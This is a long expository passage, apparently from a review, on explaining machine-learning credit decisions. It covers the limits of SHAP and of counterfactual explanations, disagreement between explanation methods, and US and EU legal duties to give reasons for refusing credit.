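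The loan officer gets five past applicants who resemble the current one. The method looks for varied matches, so one might have been refused for having few good accounts and another for heavy debts. The officer can then consider several possible reasons, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour search might return five applicants refused for the same reason. The tutorial calls such examples "arguably" better for a bank employee than the explanation it gives to applicants, but offers no evidence from bank employees.

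The tutorial's method of picking these examples has a serious flaw. For a refused applicant, its code searches only among people whom the model also classed as bad risks. It then shows the model's predictions for those people, not whether they repaid, and the model misclassified about a quarter of the applicants in that data. The officer is therefore checking one of the model's predictions against others. To find out whether a refusal was a mistake, she would need to see similar applicants who repaid. In both of the tutorial's examples, the imagined officer ends up agreeing with the model.

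The refused applicant gets a contrastive explanation, a type of counterfactual. Applicant 1272 would have been approved with a risk score of 81 instead of 65, an average account age of 66 months instead of 52, and just over 21 accounts in good standing instead of 17. This is the right kind of answer to the applicant's question, but it is poor advice. The risk score summarizes other risk markers, so an applicant can't raise it directly. The improved profile also still has only 19 accounts in total, fewer than the number in good standing. Some real records in the dataset have the same oddity, but an applicant couldn't aim for it.

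The officer and the applicant receive explanations of a neural network that was right about 72.2% of new applicants, slightly less often than the 36-term model shown to the data scientist. The bank could have used the 36-term model for everyone, so that nobody had to rely on a post-hoc estimate of what the network was doing. The applicant might still need a counterfactual, but it would describe a model that the bank's staff could read.

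A competition run by FICO gives this idea some support. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Explainability 360*, a follow-up with the same main title, that IBM entered a model of two rules that was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. FICO gave explanations of each entry to data scientists who knew the field, asked them to predict the model's output, and scored their predictions on accuracy (70% of the score) and speed (30%). IBM's entry scored highest. But the data scientists were not loan officers and made no lending decisions.

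The same follow-up describes a data-science team at a large financial institution that wanted answers to four questions:

- Which features generally matter most to the model?
- Which features drove this decision?
- What is the smallest change that would alter it?
- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

Only the first is global. Under Mehdiyev and Fettke's table, these people would have received only an intrinsic explanation of the model. Arya and colleagues admit that the toolkit inspired some of the questions, so the questions are not wholly independent evidence of what such teams need. They do show that people in the same job can have uses for both global and local explanations.

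### Transparency levels for end users

Standards bodies have also tried to specify what each group should get. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe an international engineering association's draft standard for robots and software, including systems that recommend loans. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Their shortened version for robot users has four defined levels.

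| Level | What the user gets | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Global |
| 2 | The same information as an interactive display or simulation | Global |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | Local |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | One imagined situation |

They leave level 5 undefined for robots. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* defines the general version of level 5 as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

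General information comes first here, which almost reverses the usual advice to give end users local explanations. The order is practical, since a well-designed product should already offer Level 1 and higher levels are harder to build. The levels are not cumulative for end users, so a manufacturer can answer "why" without providing a manual, and a high level doesn't guarantee that the user knows how the system works in general.

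Compliance also requires only that a system reach level 1 for at least one group, so a lender could comply by keeping records for investigators while telling applicants nothing. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that claiming compliance alone would be misleading, and that the lender should report its level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks. Compliance does not determine what applicants can demand by law.

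An assessor checks only whether a feature is present, not whether anyone understands it. A "why" button that returned a list of SHAP values could meet level 3 if the assessor accepted the list as an explanation. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that more transparency can do harm, and cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

The levels also don't specify which form of explanation a lay reader should get. Bodria and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the effort it takes to understand, which can depend on the reader's background and available time. By that definition, rules and counterfactuals seem well suited to end users. In one of their examples, which predicts income from census data, the rule is that people with no more than a college education earn at most $50,000, and the counterfactual is that someone with a master's degree would earn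 more. Both are ordinary sentences about education, while a feature contribution, with its baseline, would take more effort to interpret. However, a reader may wrongly conclude from the counterfactual that a master's degree would raise his income, when it only changes the prediction.

### Whether the reader can check the prediction

The most useful qualification to this advice concerns the task rather than the person. Some experiments find that global explanations help people, while others find that they only add work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that the difference depends on whether people can check the prediction against the source data.

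A loan officer cannot tell by looking at 23 numbers whether someone will repay over the next two years. She has to decide how far to trust the model, and knowing how it generally uses each variable may help. By contrast, a radiologist can look at the spot the software has circled and judge for herself whether it is a tumour. An explanation of how the software works gives her more to read and may not change her answer.

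This idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the four studies it rests on, two found a benefit and two did not. Ziadeh and Knoche say that the two without a benefit asked people to make predictions from text, but their own catalogue lists one as using numerical data and the other as a task about the present rather than the future. They also count Wang and Yin's experiment as favourable to global explanations, although earlier in the survey they cite it as one where global information had no effect.

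They also use "global explanation" broadly, to include model cards, documents that describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. A loan officer can learn from a model card, but not from a feature ranking, that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants. Evidence that model cards help therefore doesn't show that feature rankings help.

Being able to check the source data also protects people only against false alarms. A radiologist who looks at a circled spot can see that it isn't a tumour, but nothing draws her attention to a tumour that the software missed. Ziadeh and Knoche note that tired users may look only at what the software has highlighted, and recommend telling them what it is likely to miss. That is global information, and it is most valuable in the same tasks where their comparison suggests that global explanations mainly add to the workload.

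Their advice on domain experts is nearly the opposite of Mehdiyev and Fettke's. They argue that experts can often decide from the raw data, so experts have less use for an explanation of a single recommendation and care more about how the model works overall. They again cite Wang and Yin's experiment as support, but its participants were crowd workers. They also found that only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for, so neither side has good evidence about experts.

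### Where the premises about experts fail

Experts sometimes have to judge a whole model rather than a single case. Suppose a hospital asks a senior cardiologist whether to adopt a model. She needs to know which factors the model relies on, whether their effects make medical sense, and for which patients it tends to be wrong. She might read a few hundred local explanations and still miss a pattern that one curve would show.

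The tutorial for AI Explainability 360 lists people to whom a data scientist may have to present the whole model, including a lending expert who compares it with her own knowledge. The tutorial's curves show, for example, that predicted risk rises with the number of recent credit inquiries and that the effect of a missed payment wears off after 21 months. An experienced lender could judge whether 21 months is plausible, but the feature contributions for one applicant would not show her that threshold.

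Other experts want to improve a process. Arya and colleagues (2022) describe engineers at a chip manufacturer who used a model to estimate the quality of chips during etching. The engineers asked for a decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. IBM's researchers used an accurate neural network to help train a small tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The engineers began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers that met the specification rose by 1.3%.

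These domain experts acted on a global explanation and were clearly interested in how the model worked. The toolkit's makers reported the result, and there was no comparison group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed. Still, the result is a measured improvement in the experts' own work, which the Volvo study does not have.

Experts may also want to investigate a model's mistakes rather than justify its outputs. The IT division of a large corporation had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with almost 95% accuracy, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors. Arya and colleagues report that experts found about 80% of the contrastive explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. The experts concluded that most of the mistakes were acceptable and the explanations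 would help build trust.

Local explanations were the right choice for this purpose, but the result is also a cause for concern. The experts knew that these classifications were wrong. In daily use they would not know, and a reasonable-sounding explanation could persuade them to accept a wrong answer. A better test would have mixed correct and incorrect classifications and counted how often the explanations helped the experts tell them apart.

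The pairings for other audiences have similar exceptions. A manager answering one customer's complaint needs a local explanation. A developer may also need one, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers.

It is therefore safer to choose an explanation by the decision someone is about to make than by their job. Some people will need both local and global explanations for the same decision. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people needed local explanations as well as global ones that covered a system's biases, assumptions and limits, and in which it could help if the global ones referred to particular cases. Mehdiyev and Fettke's sequence for regulators, which goes from all the outputs to individual decisions, would suit many experts too. For example, a cardiologist who has first learned that a model is often wrong about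 patients over 85 can be more suspicious of its explanation for an 88-year-old.

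## Mathematical limits on what a local explanation can tell its reader

Matching an explanation to someone's decision helps only if the explanation contains the information they need to make it. Feature contributions often lack that information, partly because SHAP and LIME usually explain a model's score, while what affects people is the decision based on that score, such as a refused loan.

### A top-ranked feature that cannot change the decision

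Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show the gap with a model of three features, each of which is 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

score = A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3.

The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. Suppose a bank uses the rule to flag card payments as possible fraud. A1 means that the payment came from abroad, A2 that it went to a casino, and A3 that it happened at night. One payment has all three features, so it scores 22 and the bank flags it.

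Starting with all three features absent, the table gives the amount each one adds to the score in each of the six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Abroad (A1) | Casino (A2) | Night (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

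Night ranks first, yet the hour has no effect on the decision. The same payment at noon would score 2, and the bank would still flag it. The hour does not affect the decision on any other payment either, because payments abroad or at a casino score at least 1 at any hour and all others score 0. An analyst who learned that the recorded time was wrong might clear the payment, although the bank's rule would have flagged it anyway.

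One way to fix this is to apply SHAP to the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the hour correctly gets 0. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues found other rules that produce the same values for this payment.

| The bank flags a payment if it is | SHAP values | What would clear this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad or at a casino | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Changing both the place and the casino |
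| Abroad and at a casino | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Changing either one |
| Abroad only, at a casino only, or all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Changing any one of the three, including the hour |

Under the last rule, the hour matters as much as any other feature, but its value is zero. Adding "night" to a payment that is abroad but not at a casino clears it, while adding "night" to one that is both flags it, and the two effects cancel in the average.

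Fernández-Loría and colleagues found something similar using 71,938 real loans from Lending Club. They used 70% of the loans to train a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They then simulated a lender that refused anyone whose probability of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only two changes: lowering the loan amount to the average and raising the income to the average. Either change alone would have led to approval, and SHAP gave each feature 0.5. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, but the SHAP values would have stayed the same.

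Counterfactual explanations distinguished the two situations, but they also depend on the choice of comparison group. When the researchers compared four refused applicants with similar approved applicants, rather than with the average applicant, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations and low income became the main reason.

### Why a contribution may not show the direction of change

Suppose an applicant reads that her income added 0.20 to her risk score. She may want to know whether earning more would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for complex models a number like this can be no more reliable than a guess. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

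- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a comparison case to the case being explained. The theorem does not cover LIME.

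The proof assumes that some of the comparison group have values of the feature outside the range the reader is asking about, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a model uses only income, gives this applicant a score of 0.60 and has an average score of 0.40. Completeness then fixes income's contribution at 0.20. But near her income of £40,000, the score could fall with income in one such model and rise in another. Both can still average 0.40, because scores for people on much higher or lower incomes can make up the difference. She sees 0.20 in either case and can't tell which model the bank is using. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any size of contribution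 and any two patterns of behaviour near the case.

They state the result in terms of a test. A reader uses the contribution to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the score falls with income" and "the score rises with income". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any test that uses only the contributions,

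specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other, so no method that uses the contributions has a better guarantee than one that ignores them.

A contribution of zero is an equally unreliable sign that the model ignores a feature. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an example of an inference that the theorem shows to be invalid.

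The theorem has exceptions. The usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. For very small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at the exact case) gives the right answer, but few applicants are interested in changes as small as earning £10 more.

The most general solution is to run the model on altered versions of the case and see how the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by 1% or more. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. If ten features can change together, the same test takes about 20,000 trials. A bank can easily run that many on its own model, but an applicant can't run any unless the bank gives her access.

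### What makes an explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a broader question: does an explanation allow its reader to rule out anything about the model's other predictions? Their definition works in four steps:

1. Take F, the set of all models that the reader considers possible given what she already knows.
2. Keep the models in F that make the same prediction for her case.
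3. Of these, keep the models for which the same explanation would be correct.
4. Draw a random sample of other cases, and list every pattern of predictions that the models from step 2 can produce on it. Do the same for the models from step 3.

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the second list is shorter. In symbols, with S for the sample,

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0.

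An explanation that only repeats the prediction fails to meet even this seemingly low bar, which requires ruling out just one pattern. The gradient of a small decision tree also fails, because the tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, whatever the tree has learned.

The main results depend on how much the reader knows about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
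|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| SHAP contributions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a certain maximum depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree has a maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a maximum depth, or no closer case would change the result |

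The negative results hold because a very flexible model can match the explanation in a tiny region and behave in any way outside it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with a debt of £21,000. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, she can't conclude that it would also approve her with a debt of £20,000.

SHAP is uninformative even for a model that adds up one curve per feature, if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP correctly gives each curve's height at the input, relative to that curve's average, but a reader can't infer the income curve's height at £41,000 from its height at £40,000.

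A counterfactual is more useful if it is certain to be the nearest one, because every case closer to the original must then get the same result as the original. Common search programs don't guarantee that they will find the nearest one.

The result for anchors shows how strict the definition is. A rule that holds for 95% of the people who satisfy it is good evidence about the next such person, but Günther and colleagues count it as uninformative when the model could be any tree, because everyone in a given sample might be an exception. The same strictness explains why, in their framework, if one explanation is uninformative, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, provided that the rules don't overlap). Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could learn with high probability rather than certainty.

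### The global knowledge a reader needs

Günther and colleagues conclude that anyone given a local explanation should also get information about the model, such as how complex or stable it is. With enough of this global knowledge, a local explanation can become quite practical.

Suppose a bank refuses Bob because his score is 0.58 and he needed less than 0.50. SHAP attributes +0.15 to his debt of £30,000, but he can't work out from that alone how much to repay. He could if the bank added that the model is linear and that the average applicant owes £15,000. Bob owes £15,000 more than average, so each £1,000 of debt must add 0.01 to his score, and he needs to repay just over £8,000. He can't do the same calculation for his income, which is average, because its contribution would be zero whatever its weight in the model.

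A guarantee about the direction of a feature's effect can also be enough. If the bank guarantees that less debt never raises the score, an applicant who would be approved with a debt of £21,000 knows that any smaller debt would do, other things being equal. Experts and applicants therefore need facts that they would not get under the advice to give global explanations to managers and local ones to everyone else. The usual global chart, which ranks features by importance, doesn't supply these facts either.

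Some facts about a model are too weak to help much. A decision tree with a maximum depth of 20 can have more than a million endpoints, so an explanation of it might be informative in the formal sense but rule out almost nothing that matters to an applicant. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

### When methods disagree

Different methods may also give a reader conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They rarely compared the numbers, which are on different scales, but worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite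 signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on several models and datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so how much the methods disagree depends heavily on the data and on which methods are compared.

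To study how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues selected five conflicting pairs and showed them to 25 data scientists and researchers. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of its disagreements with other methods and Gradient times Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no clear way of deciding.

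Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is risky, because an explanation that correctly reveals a model's dependence on race may look wrong to someone who expects the model to be sensible. Choosing the more plausible alternative would hide the problem. The people making this choice also had technical training, and a loan officer would presumably find it harder.

Many conflicts between explanations arise because the methods calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same comparison group before interpreting a disagreement. In Bob's case, LIME would give income a coefficient of −0.008 per £1,000, while SHAP would give it a contribution of zero. Both are correct, because LIME's number is a slope and SHAP's is a contribution relative to the comparison group. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes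 other conflicts to interactions and dependence between features, and gives a method for finding groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that two models could make the same predictions and still have very different feature contributions. The contributions agreed closely between models of the same type but much less between, for example, tree-based and linear models. The explanation an applicant receives may therefore depend on the type of model, even when that choice makes no difference to her result.

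*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose among explanations without knowing the correct one. Its method, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the data who are most similar, on those features alone, to the person whose prediction is being explained. The explanation scores well if the model usually makes the same prediction for these neighbours as for that person.

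In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes. SHAP and LIME both rated blood glucose as important, but body mass index counted against diabetes in SHAP's explanation and towards it in LIME's. With four features and five neighbours, the AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the plain gradient.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models that discriminated by race or sex and had been altered so that SHAP or LIME would not reveal it. In all ten tests, AXE scored the explanations that exposed the discrimination higher. Of two older measures, which alter the inputs and track how the output changes, one failed in three of the tests and the other in seven.

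AXE is better at detecting this kind of deception, but it doesn't settle the dispute about body mass index. It uses the size of each contribution and ignores the sign, so it can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. It also measures whether features predict the model's output for similar people, not what would happen if this patient lost weight. A feature could score well only because it is correlated with one the model uses.

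### Showing that a decision was wrong

Some applicants believe the lender made a mistake, and they want to contest the decision rather than change anything about themselves. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes this from recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and asks how to get a better one, whereas someone contesting it argues that the lender should have decided differently on the same facts.

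They say a refusal can be wrong either because the applicant would have repaid the loan, or because the true probability of repayment for people with the same recorded features is high enough to meet the lender's cut-off. They then ask whether an explanation, together with a correct intuition about lending, can prove either kind of error.

When a lender refuses an applicant, a counterfactual might show that it would have approved a nearly identical applicant with £100 less debt. If both applicants deserve the same decision, the lender must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

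LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If that intuition is correct and LIME's formula fits the model well enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be inaccurate, though they may all still fall on the correct side of the cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly conclude that an anchor that conflicts with intuition reveals an error somewhere near the applicant's case, and most models have errors somewhere.

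They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant.
- The lender used incorrect data about her, and the correct data would change the result.
- Relevant information outside the model's features outweighs its prediction, as when a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts of the essay.

She can use the second kind only if she can see her data and try corrected values in the model, and a feature contribution doesn't let her do either.

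Disagreement between equally good models is a good reason for a person to review a decision, but it doesn't prove the decision was a mistake. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, but could have trained 100 equally good models, 30 of which would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. The outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, but the 30 that would approve her might be the ones that are wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a related point about a model's uncertainty, which isn't an explanation but can still help someone argue for a different decision.

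### How much simpler models help

The theorems cover every model in a family, including contrived ones that no bank would train. They may therefore describe only worst cases, and ordinary models may be easier to explain.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the contributions predicted which direction would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, but not on the three image datasets. The researchers suspect that the tabular models were simple enough that a local slope stayed accurate over a wider range.

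They also calculated how often SHAP would fail for a very simple family of one-feature models, output = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of comparison groups, SHAP gives the feature's contribution the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time, so a model's simplicity alone does not make its SHAP explanation reliable.

Smoothness helps some methods more than others. For gradients, Günther and colleagues need a limit on how quickly the slope can change, because a limit on the slope itself isn't enough. For SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the output can't change faster than a fixed rate. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, also found misleading SHAP scores in models with this kind of limit.

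The reply is most convincing for models that are close to linear. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed about as much on logistic regression as on neural networks, or less, and a reader who knows a model is linear can often work out its slopes, as Bob did for debt. But the refused Lending Club applicant was also assessed by a logistic regression, and still could not tell from the SHAP values whether one change would be enough or both were necessary.

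## Explanations for people refused credit: legal duties and tests on lending data

Applicants who are refused credit rarely get to choose the kind of explanation they receive, for example a counterfactual instead of SHAP contributions. They get a letter whose contents depend on the law that applies to the lender and on how the lender has decided to comply.

### Principal reasons in US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. The reasons must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal standards.

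This duty calls for a local explanation as a short list of features. *Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. A lawful notice can therefore omit both the direction and the size of the change she would need.

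The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The lender may list only factors that it actually scored and may not leave out a principal reason, even if it is one that might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. If a model passes an application and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, so even an accurate SHAP explanation of the score would be the wrong one to give.

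Lenders also have some freedom in how they pick the reasons. The CFPB accepts two specific methods, plus any other that gives substantially similar results. In those two, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

The choice of comparison group can change the reasons an applicant is given. Compared with all applicants, the only reason for refusing Bob is his £30,000 debt, because his £40,000 income is exactly average. But the bank could instead compare him with the applicants it narrowly approved. If they earn £48,000 and owe £27,000 on average, Bob's income adds 0.064 to his risk score and his debt adds 0.03, so income becomes the first reason. For a model like this one, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, both calculations are SHAP with different comparison groups,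 and a bank could defend either explanation.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, and according to the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

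### US guidance on complex models in 2026

The CFPB once had specific guidance on machine learning. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) describes a circular that barred lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that a second circular, issued in 2023, confirmed that the notice requirements apply whatever technology the lender uses.

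The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said that while its review continues it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from the old guidance. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that in the notice the CFPB does not dispute anything in the withdrawn documents.

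The duty to give principal reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists changes only to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

It is less clear whether the CFPB has issued new guidance on algorithms. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03, which has been withdrawn. Liput, who runs a risk-management company, may have confused the two. *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (Hosie, Johnson and Yarows, 2026) covers the CFPB's activity in May 2026 in detail and does not mention a new circular. Either way, lenders would have to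 give applicants the same reasons.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

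An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the agency's formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used.

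The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, though the Court did not require this. Such an explanation is very close to a counterfactual one, and a list of SHAP values would not provide it.

This form is in some tension with the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A counterfactual is weak evidence that a decision was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues argued. CK would have a better chance of proving a mistake by using her separate right to see the data the agency held about her and check their accuracy.

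Companies cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They have to show the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect the person. The Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

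Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The main elements are local information. To understand the system's role, a refused applicant would need to know whether the score settled the outcome or a loan officer could have overruled it, which no local or global feature ranking shows.

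The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not delay Article 86, but the article depends on those rules, so applicants' right under it could take effect before it covers any credit model.

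| Law | Scope of the explanation | Does it have to state what would change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Local: the main factors behind this refusal | No |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Both: how the procedure works and how it produced this result | No, but stating it may be enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Both: the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of this decision | Not expressly |

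### From SHAP scores to a letter

None of these laws prescribes a method, so lenders have had to choose one. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe the common practice in the United States:

1. Run SHAP or LIME on the refused applicant's prediction.
2. Rank the features by their contributions and keep the top four.
3. Turn each one into a stock phrase, known as a reason code.
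4. Print the phrases in the letter.

They base this description largely on a 2023 report by FinRegLab, a research organisation, and did not collect letters from lenders. But the procedure follows naturally from the regulation, since SHAP ranks features and the CFPB's commentary suggests a limit of four reasons.

The applicant sees less than an analyst. An analyst looking at Bob's SHAP values knows that his debt added 0.15 to his score and may know what the average applicant owes, but Bob's letter might contain only the words "amount of debt".

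Cheon and colleagues say an explanation gives "reasons without recourse" when the applicant could not get approved by changing any of the features it lists. This can happen because a feature's contribution may not show what would happen if the feature changed, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. It can also happen because SHAP and LIME ignore whether the applicant can change the feature.

### The responsiveness score

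Their alternative is to rank features by how often changing them would work. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that feature that would lead to approval. In symbols, for a refused person x, a model f and a feature j,

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval, for a drawn at random from Aⱼ(x) ),

where Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes that the person could make by acting on feature j alone. Each change includes its automatic side effects. For instance, nobody can add five years to their credit history without also getting five years older.

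Someone has to write the rules that define this set of permitted changes. The rules might fix a person's age, require the number of late payments to be a whole number, or rule out savings without a savings account. If the features take only a few values, a program lists every permitted change and runs the model on each. Otherwise it runs the model on a random sample of them.

Their small example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom the model refuses.

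| Change | Model's decision | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Go down to 2 loans | Approve | |
| Go down to 1 loan | Refuse | |
| Go down to 0 loans | Approve | 2/3 for loans |
| Find a guarantor | Approve | 1 for guarantor |
| Change age | Impossible | 0 for age |

The letter would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age. If the applicant can find a guarantor, any lender using this model will approve him. The advice about loans is less reliable, because he would still be refused if he paid off two of the three. A score of 2/3 doesn't tell him which number of loans to avoid, but a counterfactual such as "you would have been approved with two loans" does.

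The score also treats every possible change as equally likely. Paying off one loan counts as much as paying off all three, and finding a guarantor may be harder than either. Cheon and colleagues suggest one version that accounts for how hard each change is, and another that checks whether a change would still work if other features shifted slightly in the meantime.

If every feature scores zero, either the applicant must change several features together to be approved, or no change he can make will be enough. A program can tell these cases apart by also testing combinations of changes, but an ordinary list of four reasons looks the same in both.

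### Who could have been approved

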